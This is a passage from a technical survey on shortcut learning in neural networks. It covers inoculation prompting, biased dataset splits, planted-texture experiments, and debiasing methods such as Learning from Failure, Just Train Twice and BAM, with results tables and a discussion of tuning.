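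One of the six instructions tested was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost by relying on the shortcut. Even the worst did substantially better than training on unchanged prompts and adding a warning at test time. Instructions that described the correlation worked better than ones that told the model which ratings to give, and explicitly identifying ambiance as one of the listed categories also helped.

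The training data contained no exceptions to the rule about ambiance, so reweighting or resampling would have had nothing to emphasize. Inoculation can still work because the model can already judge sentiment to some extent before this training, and can use an instruction that describes the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues summarize the effect as

change in reliance = k × (reliance that training rewards − reliance that the instruction already produces)

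where k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model starts with 10% reliance on the shortcut and the training data reward 90%. If the instruction alone raises reliance to 80%, training has to add only 10 points, and with k = 1 the model ends up at 20% without the instruction. With ordinary prompts, it would end up at 90%.

The formula predicts that an instruction protects better if the model follows it more closely before training. To test this, Wichers and colleagues gave each instruction to the original model and subtracted its accuracy on reversed data from its accuracy on data with the training correlation. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training, provided they have test data on which the shortcut fails.

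*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal account that closely resembles a product of experts. It measures how much an instruction raises the original model's log-probability for a response. Training with the instruction in place subtracts this amount from what the model still has to learn. The instruction thus serves the same function as the helper, except that the main model itself supplies the helper's prediction.

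The method also worked in a second experiment, where food was the shortcut and the prompts did not list the topics. It did no significant harm when the training data contained no shortcut. However, when the test prompt asked for reliance on ambiance, a model trained with an inoculation instruction relied on it more than an ordinarily trained model did.

The instruction's content may not be what protects the model. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that any fixed prompt used throughout training can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Without the prompt, the model then shows less of the unwanted behavior, but possibly also less of the skill that the training was meant to teach. This cannot be the main explanation in the restaurant experiment, because instructions that falsely described food or shoe size as the shortcut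 worked much worse than correct ones. It could still account for part of the gain. Riché and Warncke tested a simple remedy, varying the wording of the instruction during training.

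## Using amplified shortcuts to test and study models

The methods described so far make one network biased in order to make another robust. Training data that amplify a shortcut can also be used to test models. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) propose training a language model only on the examples that fit a dataset's shortcuts and testing it only on the examples that don't.

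Dataset builders usually filter out training examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, rather than amplifying the shortcut. Reif and Schwartz object that filtering probably never removes every shortcut, and that the subtle ones left behind are harder to notice. They propose using their splits alongside a dataset's normal training and test sets, and do not recommend deliberately collecting biased data.

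### Three ways to split a dataset

The procedure sorts the training and test sets into aligned examples and exceptions, then trains the model on the aligned examples and tests it on the exceptions. For comparison, Reif and Schwartz train the same model on the full training set and on a random sample the size of the aligned part, and test it on the same exceptions. The random sample controls for the amount of data, so a drop in accuracy reflects the lack of exceptions in training.

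Nobody has to name a shortcut. A smaller language model, RoBERTa-base, does the sorting in one of three ways:

- **Training dynamics.** The model trains on the dataset, and its probability for each correct label is averaged over the epochs. The examples with the lowest averages count as exceptions. The model makes predictions on the test examples after each epoch but never trains on them.
- **Partial inputs.** The calculation is the same, but the model sees only the second sentence of a pair, like He and colleagues' helper, or the first of two questions.
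- **Minority labels within clusters.** The method groups the training examples into ten clusters by their representations in a trained model. An example is an exception if its label is not the most common one in its cluster. Each test example joins the cluster of the most similar training example.

Ordinary clustering works poorly for the third method because a model trained on the task already groups examples by label. On a sentiment dataset, fewer than 5% of the examples in an average cluster had a minority label. Reif and Schwartz therefore trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to predict provisional clusters instead of labels and clustered its representations. This raised the share to 15%.

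They split MultiNLI, QQP, ANLI and WANLI. In QQP, the task is to recognize whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. ANLI and WANLI have the same format as MultiNLI, but their makers tried to include fewer examples that a model can solve with shortcuts. The aligned part makes up between 79% and 87% of each training set. The table shows the accuracy of a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on the exceptions after training on all the data and after training on the aligned part alone.

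| Dataset | Training dynamics | Partial inputs | Minority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 59.9% → 51.7% | 79.7% → 68.2% | 71.9% → 50.5% |
| QQP | 59.4% → 49.0% | 78.6% → 60.3% | 73.5% → 31.3% |
| WANLI | 19.7% → 13.7% | 59.5% → 43.5% | 60.2% → 25.8% |
| ANLI | 14.8% → 5.8% | 34.9% → 16.0% | 44.3% → 12.3% |
| Mean drop | 8.4 points | 16.2 points | 32.5 points |

The mean drops for a second model, DeBERTa-large, were 11.8, 15.4 and 31.1 percentage points. Averaging the two models gives the headline figures of 10.1, 15.8 and 31.8 percentage points, though Reif and Schwartz print them with a percent sign. RoBERTa-large's average accuracy on the minority-label tests, where the drop was largest, fell from 62.5% to 30.0%, a relative loss of more than half.

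After training on aligned examples, RoBERTa-large lost 2.0 points on the ordinary MultiNLI test set and 3.7 on the QQP one, so these tests would hardly have revealed its increased reliance on shortcuts. Training on a random sample of the same size lowered scores by at most two points on either test.

The minority-label split of MultiNLI also amplified a known shortcut, word overlap. HANS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words, and in half of them the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on those pairs fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, while it stayed at 99.8% on the pairs where the second sentence does follow. The clustering had found examples that break the word-overlap rule, although nobody had specified that rule. The new test set also covers more than HANS, since accuracy on it fell for all three labels.

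The size of a drop is still a poor measure of how biased a dataset is. Reif and Schwartz chose their clustering settings to produce the largest possible drop on the sentiment dataset, which gave the minority-label method an advantage over the other two. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which introduced the training-dynamics method, found that the hardest examples to learn are often mislabeled. Even a model that had learned the task perfectly would get the mislabeled examples wrong, which probably helps explain why accuracy on two of these test sets starts below 20%, when guessing would give about 33%. Some of the test sets are also small. The one for WANLI has around 600 examples, which gives a sampling error of about two points.

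### Putting the exceptions back

Reif and Schwartz then returned some of the exceptions to the training data, using the minority-label splits. Returning 20% of them closed about half of the gap. Accuracy rose slowly after that, and even with 70% returned, it was still lower than with the full training set.

In MultiNLI, a fifth of the exceptions is about 16,600 sentence pairs, or 5% of the resulting training set. That share is as high as in most shortcut benchmarks. The model learned a good deal from these pairs, but much less from each further batch.

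Two standard methods for training robust models hardly helped when the exceptions were missing. Utama and colleagues' method uses a briefly trained copy of the model to reduce the weight of aligned examples. The other method trains only on the third of the examples whose predicted probabilities varied most during training.

| Training | MultiNLI exceptions | QQP exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples, ordinary training | 50.5% | 31.3% |
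| Aligned examples, reweighted | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Aligned examples, most variable third | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| All examples, ordinary training | 71.9% | 73.5% |

The largest gain is 1.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs. Because the exceptions had been removed, neither method had anything to emphasize, so the result is weak evidence of how well they work on ordinary data. Reif and Schwartz did not test methods that don't need exceptions, such as editing examples to create new ones or describing the shortcut in the prompt.

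### Whether the data determine the rule

Learning the wrong rule is arguably not an error if the training data fit both rules equally well. Suppose someone removed all 240 exceptions from Waterbirds. A rule based on the background and a rule based on the bird would then both classify every training photograph correctly. If a network learned the background rule, its low score on the exceptions would show which feature it learns when the training data support both equally.

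Reif and Schwartz reply that aligned examples still contain the core feature, so a model can learn it from them. They point to methods, mostly for images, that encourage a network to learn several predictive features instead of only the easiest one. They think such methods are rare in language research partly because the bias in a text dataset is hard to control, and they say their splits make it possible to control it. They also say removing every identified exception is not essential to the proposal.

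The first part of this reply shows that a model could learn the intended rule, but not why it should learn that rule rather than a shortcut. The experiment with returned exceptions is a better answer. With 16,600 training pairs that contradict the shortcuts, the data favor the intended rule, yet the model still made many more errors than after full training. A split that keeps a small, fixed share of exceptions would therefore be a fairer test of learning. The version with none is more useful for comparing which rules different models tend to learn. DeBERTa-large, for example, scored between 5 and 10 points higher than RoBERTa-large on all four minority-label tests after training on aligned examples, although its accuracy had dropped by almost as much.

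Large language models are too expensive to retrain for every test, so researchers more often test models that are already trained. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) combined several simple biases in the same test. Three large language models did much worse on these combinations than on HANS, and worse with five biases than with three. Larger models generally did better. Researchers can use a test like this to find out whether a model is vulnerable, but not to identify which part of the training data made it so.

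### Making a cue reliable early or late

Reif and Schwartz excluded the exceptions throughout training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead varied how reliable a shortcut was at the start of training. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph. With probability p, it was the texture assigned to the object's class. At p = 0.1 the texture is useless for predicting the class, and at p = 1 it is a perfect predictor.

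They trained two image networks from scratch at different values of p and then fine-tuned them on images whose texture was highly predictive. The test images paired each object with the texture of a different class. The table gives the average for the two networks.

| Early reliability of texture | Correct, before fine-tuning | Follows texture, before | Correct, after one epoch | Follows texture, after one epoch |
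|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Making the texture unreliable at the start of training clearly reduced reliance on it, but one epoch of fine-tuning on shortcut-rich data removed most of the benefit. After 48 epochs, every version followed the texture on nearly all test images. BAM and DPR do the reverse. They start with a heavily biased network and make it robust by training it on exceptions to the shortcut. In both cases, later training data can override what a network learned first.

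How fast this happens depends on the task. After one epoch of biased fine-tuning on handwritten digits with textured strokes, a small convolutional network still classified 63.3% of the conflicting images correctly if the early reliability had been 25%, but only 12.5% if it had been 75%.

Park and colleagues also lowered the quality of the early images while keeping the texture perfectly predictive of the class. The networks then classified none of the conflicting photographs correctly, so lowering image quality cannot replace breaking the correlation.

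Freezing a network's features gives some protection against shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that features learned from clean data make a network more robust, because the final layers then have to use the core feature. Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. When the texture was 75% reliable, these classifiers got 44.9% of the conflicting images right, compared with 8.8% for networks trained from scratch. But when the texture was perfectly reliable, their accuracy fell to 11.4%, and they followed the texture 85.5% of the time. Anyone who fine-tunes a robust network therefore has to check the new data for the old shortcut.

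### When a stronger shortcut helps

A more reliable shortcut did harm in all of these experiments, but *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes a case where it helped. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify the sum of a list of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The transformers had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads per layer. An attention head selects which positions in the list to read from.

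The table shows the percentage of 30 training runs in which the network at some point classified all 2,048 conflicting test lists correctly.

| Network | 50% aligned | 70% aligned | 90% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At 50%, the shortcut is unrelated to the label. The two-layer networks did worst there and best when 90% of the examples were aligned.

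Chou and Hoang explain this by shortcut saturation, the stage of training at which the aligned examples have almost no loss and the exceptions drive further learning. If r is the share of aligned examples, the average exception should produce a gradient at least r/(1 − r) times as large as the average aligned example does. For example, at r = 0.9, a network that looks only at the largest number has its lowest loss when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The gradient on the correct answer's logit then has a magnitude of 0.1 for an aligned example and 0.9 for an exception, a ratio of nine. Chou and Hoang measured ratios of 8.8 in networks with one layer and one head, and 16.8 in networks with two layers and two heads.

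A ratio of nine is not enough to move the network off the shortcut, because aligned examples are also nine times as common. The total gradients from the two groups are therefore equal in size, and they cancel if they point in opposite directions. They were nearly opposite in the one-layer networks, which stayed on the shortcut for all 15,000 epochs. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the true rule while the first still computes the shortcut. In the successful runs with two layers and two heads, the two gradients no longer opposed each other at the end of training. But the ratio of 16.8 was also measured at the end of training, when most of those runs had already succeeded, so it may be a result of generalization rather than its cause.

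*Complexity Matters* reached the opposite conclusion with a similar calculation. The core feature is correct for both aligned examples and exceptions, so their gradients toward it add up. At r = 0.9, the total is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing. In general, a learned shortcut multiplies the gradient toward the core feature by 4r(1 − r), which is 0.36 here. In the paper's experiments, stronger correlations did slow the learning of the core feature.

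The two studies differ in how the shortcut relates to the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, the two features use separate inputs. In Chou and Hoang's task, the largest number is one of the five the network must add, so learning whether it is odd is also a step toward the solution. Their measurements fit this explanation. When the networks with two layers and two heads followed the shortcut most closely, they already scored 0.80 out of a possible 0.87 on how distinctly they represented odd and even numbers. With balanced data, the score at the corresponding point was 0.29. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) notes that gradient descent learns odd-or-even functions more easily when the inputs are biased, because the network can then learn them in steps.

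Saturation does not easily explain the results on another of Chou and Hoang's tasks. The network had to find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. Networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in 93% of runs when 15% of the examples were aligned and in 90% when half were, but in none at 33%, where the shortcut is useless. At 15%, a network that uses only the first number does best by giving each of the other two answers a probability of about 0.425. Its loss on the majority of examples is then about 0.86, far from saturated. The first number is informative in both successful cases, so learning in steps seems the more likely explanation.

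The benefit of depth is also uncertain. When the shortcut in the remainder task was the largest number, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs with two layers and two heads also reached perfect accuracy at 90% alignment, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut.

Chou and Hoang did not test their explanation by changing the gradients directly, and they did not try any methods for training robust networks. Their result gives no reason to avoid balancing a dataset like Colored MNIST, where networks trained on uncorrelated data did best by a wide margin.

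### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Experimenters who plant a shortcut can set its reliability, strength and timing, which helps them work out what caused a change in the network. Such experiments can show, for instance, that fine-tuning can restore a shortcut, but not which shortcuts a model trained on ordinary data relies on, or how much. Planted textures are also unusually convenient, because they are separate from the object and the experimenters know exactly which label each one indicates.

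Whether a network appears to rely on a known cue can depend on the test. Researchers often combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and record which one the network's prediction matches. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the textures in these images still contain color and parts of the object's outline, and recommends suppressing one kind of information at a time. In that test, convolutional networks seemed to depend more on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that the alterations may not have been equally destructive. They compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with distortion, which disrupts shape, at strengths that made the categories about equally hard to separate. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy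 from blurring than from distortion, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

Jiang and colleagues add that images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, not how much it needs each cue on ordinary images. In the texture experiments of Park and colleagues, for example, classifiers trained on fixed features usually followed a perfectly reliable texture when the cues conflicted, but still recognized 35.6% of the objects when the texture was absent.

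Testing whether a model relies on a natural shortcut also requires changing the cue itself. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when a pair contains the word "never", but this correlation alone doesn't show that a model uses the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model propose surface patterns like this and kept those reliably associated with a label. A second language model then edited each pattern out of a sample of examples without changing the correct answer, and a third checked the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label consistently fell, they concluded that the classifier relied on the pattern.

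The language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the patterns associated with contradiction, although both models had learned from the same data. In sentiment classification, Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns that correlated with the labels but none that the models relied on. Training on data balanced for those patterns did not help.

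## Tuning, failure and the alternatives

A biased network is good enough if its mistakes fall mainly on the exceptions to the shortcut. One way to check is to compare its accuracy on data with the training bias and on unbiased data. Let a be its accuracy on aligned examples, c its accuracy on conflicting ones, ρ the share of aligned examples in the biased data and C the number of classes. If each class has one matching shortcut value, 1/C of the unbiased data is aligned, and the difference between the two accuracies is

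gap = (ρ − 1/C) × (a − c)

A network that uses only the shortcut has a = 100% and c = 0%. Its gap is 89 points on Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, but only 45 points on a balanced two-class dataset with 5% exceptions, so a gap means little unless we know the largest value the dataset allows. Lee and colleagues' GCE-trained networks had a gap of only 73 points on Colored MNIST, mainly because some of them had not finished learning the colors, while their BFFHQ networks had learned too much of the actual task. Longer training might help the Colored MNIST networks but would probably harm the BFFHQ ones, so it helps to look at a and c separately.

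Building an error set requires these accuracies on the training examples, where memorization can remove a gap that remains on new data.

Another check compares the weights that aligned and conflicting examples receive when the robust network trains. The conflicting examples' share of the total weight is more informative than the gap between the two weights. In the earlier example of Learning from Failure, with 990 aligned and 10 conflicting examples, the weights were 0.03 and 0.76, so the gap was 0.73 and the conflicting examples had 20% of the total weight. If the aligned weight rose to 0.06, the gap would fall only to 0.70, but the conflicting share would fall to 11%. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, with an upsampling factor of 100, the average weight is 49 for conflicting photographs and 4 for aligned ones, and the conflicting photographs have 39% of the total.

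Liu and colleagues checked how well their error sets captured the group on which an ordinary network did worst.

| Dataset | Group's share of training data | Group's share of error set | Share of group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the error set was only about twice its share of the training data. MultiNLI is also the dataset where Just Train Twice closed the smallest part of the gap to group DRO.

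All these checks need shortcut labels. The accuracy gap needs them only for a test sample, while the other checks need them for training examples. A small sample can be enough to estimate what share of the error set is exceptions, but it is harder to estimate how many exceptions lie outside it. In Waterbirds, 123 of the 4,538 photographs outside Liu and colleagues' error set were exceptions, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three.

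Even without labels, an almost empty error set suggests memorization, and one that changes a lot with the random seed suggests that the network has not learned a stable rule. But a large, stable error set does not prove that the network relies on a shortcut.

### What tuning costs

Most methods that train without group labels still use those labels to choose settings. Liu and colleagues tuned three such methods twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. One of them, CVaR DRO, trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

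| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to more epochs and a weaker penalty on large weights, both of which make memorization easier.

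Published comparisons do not always show that a method was tuned with group labels. *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice among the methods that use no group labels for validation, but the 86.7% it reports is the result Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning with those labels.

The labeled validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the usual set, or 119 photographs, and 76.0% with a twentieth. BAM was less sensitive, falling from 89.8% with the full set to 86.2% with a twentieth. However, labeling even 60 photographs requires someone to know what the shortcut is.

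### Tuning by the difference between classes

For BAM, Li and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the ordinary class labels. They choose the settings and stopping point with the smallest average difference in validation accuracy between pairs of classes:

class difference = 2 / (C(C − 1)) × Σ |accuracy on class i − accuracy on class j|

The sum runs over all pairs of classes, and C is the number of classes. The accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups. Therefore, if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, no two classes do either, and the class difference is at most ε. A small class difference is necessary for similar group accuracies but does not guarantee them.

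The next table compares the worst-group accuracy from this rule with that from tuning with group labels. Li and colleagues ran both methods themselves, with three random seeds.

| Dataset | BAM, group labels | BAM, class difference | Just Train Twice, group labels | Just Train Twice, class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.2% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 83.5% | 80.1% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
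| MultiNLI | 71.2% | 70.8% | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| CivilComments | 79.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The rule loses about three points on CelebA, where its results also vary more between seeds, and less than two elsewhere. These losses are small compared with the 24 and 41 points Liu and colleagues lost by tuning Just Train Twice by average accuracy.

The rule could still mislead badly. A network that classified Waterbirds by background alone would be right on 95.0% of each class in the training data, so the class difference would be almost zero, but its worst-group accuracy would be exactly zero. The rule works on real networks probably because they also favor the more common class. For example, Liu and colleagues' biased network misclassified 17% of the waterbirds and 2% of the landbirds in the training set, a class difference of 15 points.

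Li and colleagues tested datasets with balanced classes, and in every setting they tried, a smaller class difference went with higher worst-group accuracy. All of these tasks had two or three classes. On the original Waterbirds, the class difference sometimes fluctuated abnormally after the first 30 epochs, when the network was no longer learning anything useful, so they ignored results where the difference had jumped by more than 10 points between measurements. They also searched only narrow ranges of settings, such as one or two epochs for the first stage on CelebA, close to the values that Liu and colleagues had found with group labels. Someone with a new dataset would not have these values to start from.

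Another option is to skip selection and use the network from the last training step, as Echoes does. *Bias In, Bias Out?* shows how much accuracy this can lose. Its method, BISE, extracts a less biased subnetwork from an ordinary network. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for the ordinary network, 67.9% for the last subnetwork and 80.4% for the subnetwork that did best on a validation set. Selection therefore added 12.5 points, compared with 8.3 from the method without it. On a version of MNIST with background color as the shortcut, selection added only 0.4 to 2.5 points.

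### When the validation data have the wrong mix

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested what happens when the validation data and the test data have different proportions of each group. They chose settings by the measure

Acc(α) = Σ p^α × accuracy / Σ p^α

where both sums run over the groups and p is a group's share of the training data. At α = 0, every group counts equally, and at α = 1, the groups count in proportion to their size. Negative values favor small groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias. The table applies the formula to Liu and colleagues' ordinary network on Waterbirds and to the imaginary background-only network.

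| α | Ordinary training | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 74.0% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 99.7% |

At α = 2, the background-only network looks better.

Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with every combination of three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, then selected among the nine resulting versions at seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men depended heavily on α for group DRO and two other methods that use shortcut labels. The two methods with the most stable results did not improve on ordinary training. The accuracy of Learning from Failure varied widely on blond men and on the other groups.

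Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published CelebA result for Learning from Failure. With the usual q of 0.7, accuracy was 86% on blond men but low on everyone else. The best value, q = 0.1, gave an unbiased accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. Nam and colleagues had reported 84.24% for Learning from Failure and 70.25% for ordinary training. Both groups used a ResNet-18, so the ten-point difference between their results for ordinary training probably comes from how they trained and tuned the networks. Shrestha and colleagues tuned ordinary training with the same search as the other methods, although they ran each CelebA model only once.

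### How the error set goes wrong

**Mislabeled examples.** A biased network's errors can include mislabeled examples as well as exceptions. Suppose 5% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong at random and the biased network used only the background. Its error set would hold 228 correctly labeled exceptions and 228 aligned photographs with wrong labels. After upsampling by a factor of 100, wrong labels would make up 46% of the training data. Someone looking through the error set would quickly notice the wrong labels, but accuracy figures alone might not reveal the cause of a poor result. The damage also depends on how a method uses the exceptions, and Hwang and colleagues found SelecMix relatively robust to wrong labels.

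Reif and Schwartz found that reweighting and selecting examples hardly help when the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. The biased network's error set is then small and contains mostly hard or mislabeled examples. The error set can also be small because the network has memorized the exceptions. It is easy to tell the two cases apart by training the biased network on half of the data and testing it on the other half. If exceptions exist, the network will misclassify many of those it has not seen.

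Correcting for shortcuts can do harm when the data contain no harmful shortcut. Diffusing DeBias did no harm on ordinary CIFAR-10. *Let Samples Speak* reports a test on CelebA with the roles reversed, so that the network predicts gender and hair color is the shortcut. Ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.56%. The method raised this to 92.43%, with a small drop in average accuracy from 98.60% to 95.81%.

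If the biased network learns only one of several shortcuts, its mistakes can lead the robust network to learn another. *Bias In, Bias Out?* gives an example on Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of the background each have a color that predicts the digit.

| Left color | Right color | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% |
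| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The ordinary network relied on the color on the left. Learning from Failure removed that reliance almost completely, but the robust network used the color on the right instead. Testing only for reliance on the left color would have made the method look successful, even though the average over the four groups fell from 58.2% to 52.0%.

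Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, report a similar failure on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 33.2% with ordinary training, 35.6% with Learning from Failure and 33.3% with Just Train Twice.

Learning from Failure did better on Biased MNIST, which Shrestha and colleagues built with seven shortcuts, including the digit's color, its position and the shapes around it. It reached 56.6% unbiased accuracy, against 42.0% for ordinary training. Each shortcut held for only 70% of training images. If the seven varied independently within each class, only 8% of images would fit all of them. Because every shortcut has so many exceptions, the robust network cannot simply switch from one to another.

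All five methods that used shortcut labels did worse than ordinary training on Biased MNIST, even when they had labels for all seven shortcuts. The number of groups seems to be part of the reason. On a dataset of questions about images, group DRO reached 46.9% with two groups and 10.8% with 115, while ordinary training reached 44.8%. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) avoids splitting the data into ever smaller groups by training a separate encoder for each shortcut, then penalizing the main network for following the directions these encoders found. This method still requires a label for every shortcut on every training example.

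In CelebA, blond women are usually counted as aligned, yet they were 5.4 times as common in Liu and colleagues' error set as in the training data. They made up about three quarters of the error set because blond is a rare class, covering only 15% of the people in CelebA. Comparing class proportions in the error set and the training data is enough to spot this problem without shortcut labels.

Flagging a rare class can be harmful, but it helped Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. When a method does this, part of its gain may come from balancing the classes, which needs no biased network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports 81.2% on Waterbirds for ordinary training with balanced classes, compared with the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues got without balancing. Part of that gap may come from other differences in the two papers' training setups, but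 a class-balanced ordinary network is still a fairer baseline than an unbalanced one.

### Is a deliberately biased network necessary?

Some of the methods from 2025 and 2026 that look like alternatives to the two-network scheme still train a network to favor easy examples.

| Method | Deliberately favors easy examples | Where it uses shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sebra | Yes | Validation, for tuning |
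| Memorization-guided selection | Yes | None |
| BISE, main version | No | Training |
| BISE, version without shortcut labels | Yes | None for training |
| *Let Samples Speak* | No | None |
| CHORD | No | None |

Sebra ranks the examples in each class by how strongly they show a shortcut, instead of dividing them into aligned and conflicting. In each epoch, it ranks and removes the examples whose correct label has a probability above a threshold. Once the examples that fit the easiest shortcut are gone, the network turns to the next easiest. The remaining examples have the weight

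u = p^(1/β)

where β is a setting. This is the GCE factor with q = 1/β. A second network then learns from the ranking through a contrastive loss.

On UrbanCars, Kappiyath and colleagues compared the ranking with the true order, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. Ranking examples by when an ordinary network learned them scored 0.12. Removing learned examples raised the score to 0.79, and adding the weight, which resembles GCE, raised it to 0.85. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing examples.

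Sebra reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, close to group DRO's 75.7%. On a CelebA task with two shortcuts, it reached 65.3%, compared with 38.7% for Just Train Twice. The CelebA comparison is less reliable because Kappiyath and colleagues tuned Sebra on a labeled validation set, but their figures for ordinary training, Just Train Twice and group DRO are identical to those in Echoes, which did not use a validation set to choose a stopping point.

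Memorization-guided selection also needs a biased network. Its first stage trains this network by weighting each example by exp(−loss / median loss), updated after every epoch. Since the loss is −ln p, this weight equals p^(1/m), where m is the median loss, so it also has the form of the GCE factor. As the network learns, m falls and the exponent grows. An example with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.01 when the median loss is 0.5, and 10⁻¹⁰ when it is 0.1. A second network then learns what the first cannot predict, and the losses of the two networks determine which examples to keep.

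Ordinary training on the chosen tenth of the Waterbirds data reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.2% on a random tenth and 92.7% on a random tenth balanced with group labels. Since all three used the same training procedure, the results suggest that the selection works mainly by balancing the groups.

BISE assumes that an ordinary network may already contain a less biased one. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns which neurons or filters to switch off. The main version uses shortcut labels to give small groups more weight and to penalize information about the shortcut in the remaining features. The version without shortcut labels needs a biased network to supply substitutes. On CelebA, this version raised accuracy from 76.5% to 85.1% without selection on a validation set and removed about two thirds of the parameters. These figures are averages over the three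 best seeds, so they are somewhat optimistic.

### Correcting an ordinary network's features

Other methods also keep an ordinary network's features but change how its last layer uses them. If the features describe both the bird and the background, a new last layer can give more weight to the bird. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, retrains the last layer on a small set of examples balanced with group labels. A later version, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), uses the ordinary network's confidence to decide which examples to emphasize, and needs group labels only for tuning.

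*Let Samples Speak* needs no group labels at all. It calculates the average feature vector of each class, called its centroid, and treats an example as an exception if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. In the paper's theoretical model, the core feature has size 1, the shortcut has size B, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples. The rule separates the exceptions perfectly if

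(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

The shortcut has to be only 1.05 times as large as the core feature when ρ = 0.95, but 2.2 times as large when ρ = 0.6. This method replaces the biased network but still depends on a strong shortcut, because the condition has the same form as the one for a shortcut to lead early in training.

The method then rescales the features to reduce the difference between the exceptions and the rest of their class, and trains a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from both groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.9% with rescaling alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone and 91.4% with both.

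Li and colleagues, who wrote *Let Samples Speak* (not BAM), extended this approach in CHORD. It looks for exceptions in several representations, most of them from networks pretrained on other tasks. For each proposed split, it learns a rescaling of the ordinary network's features that reduces the difference between the two parts, and keeps only the exceptions that this rescaling moves back to their own class. A mislabeled photograph should usually fail this test, because removing the background's influence does not make a landbird look like a waterbird.

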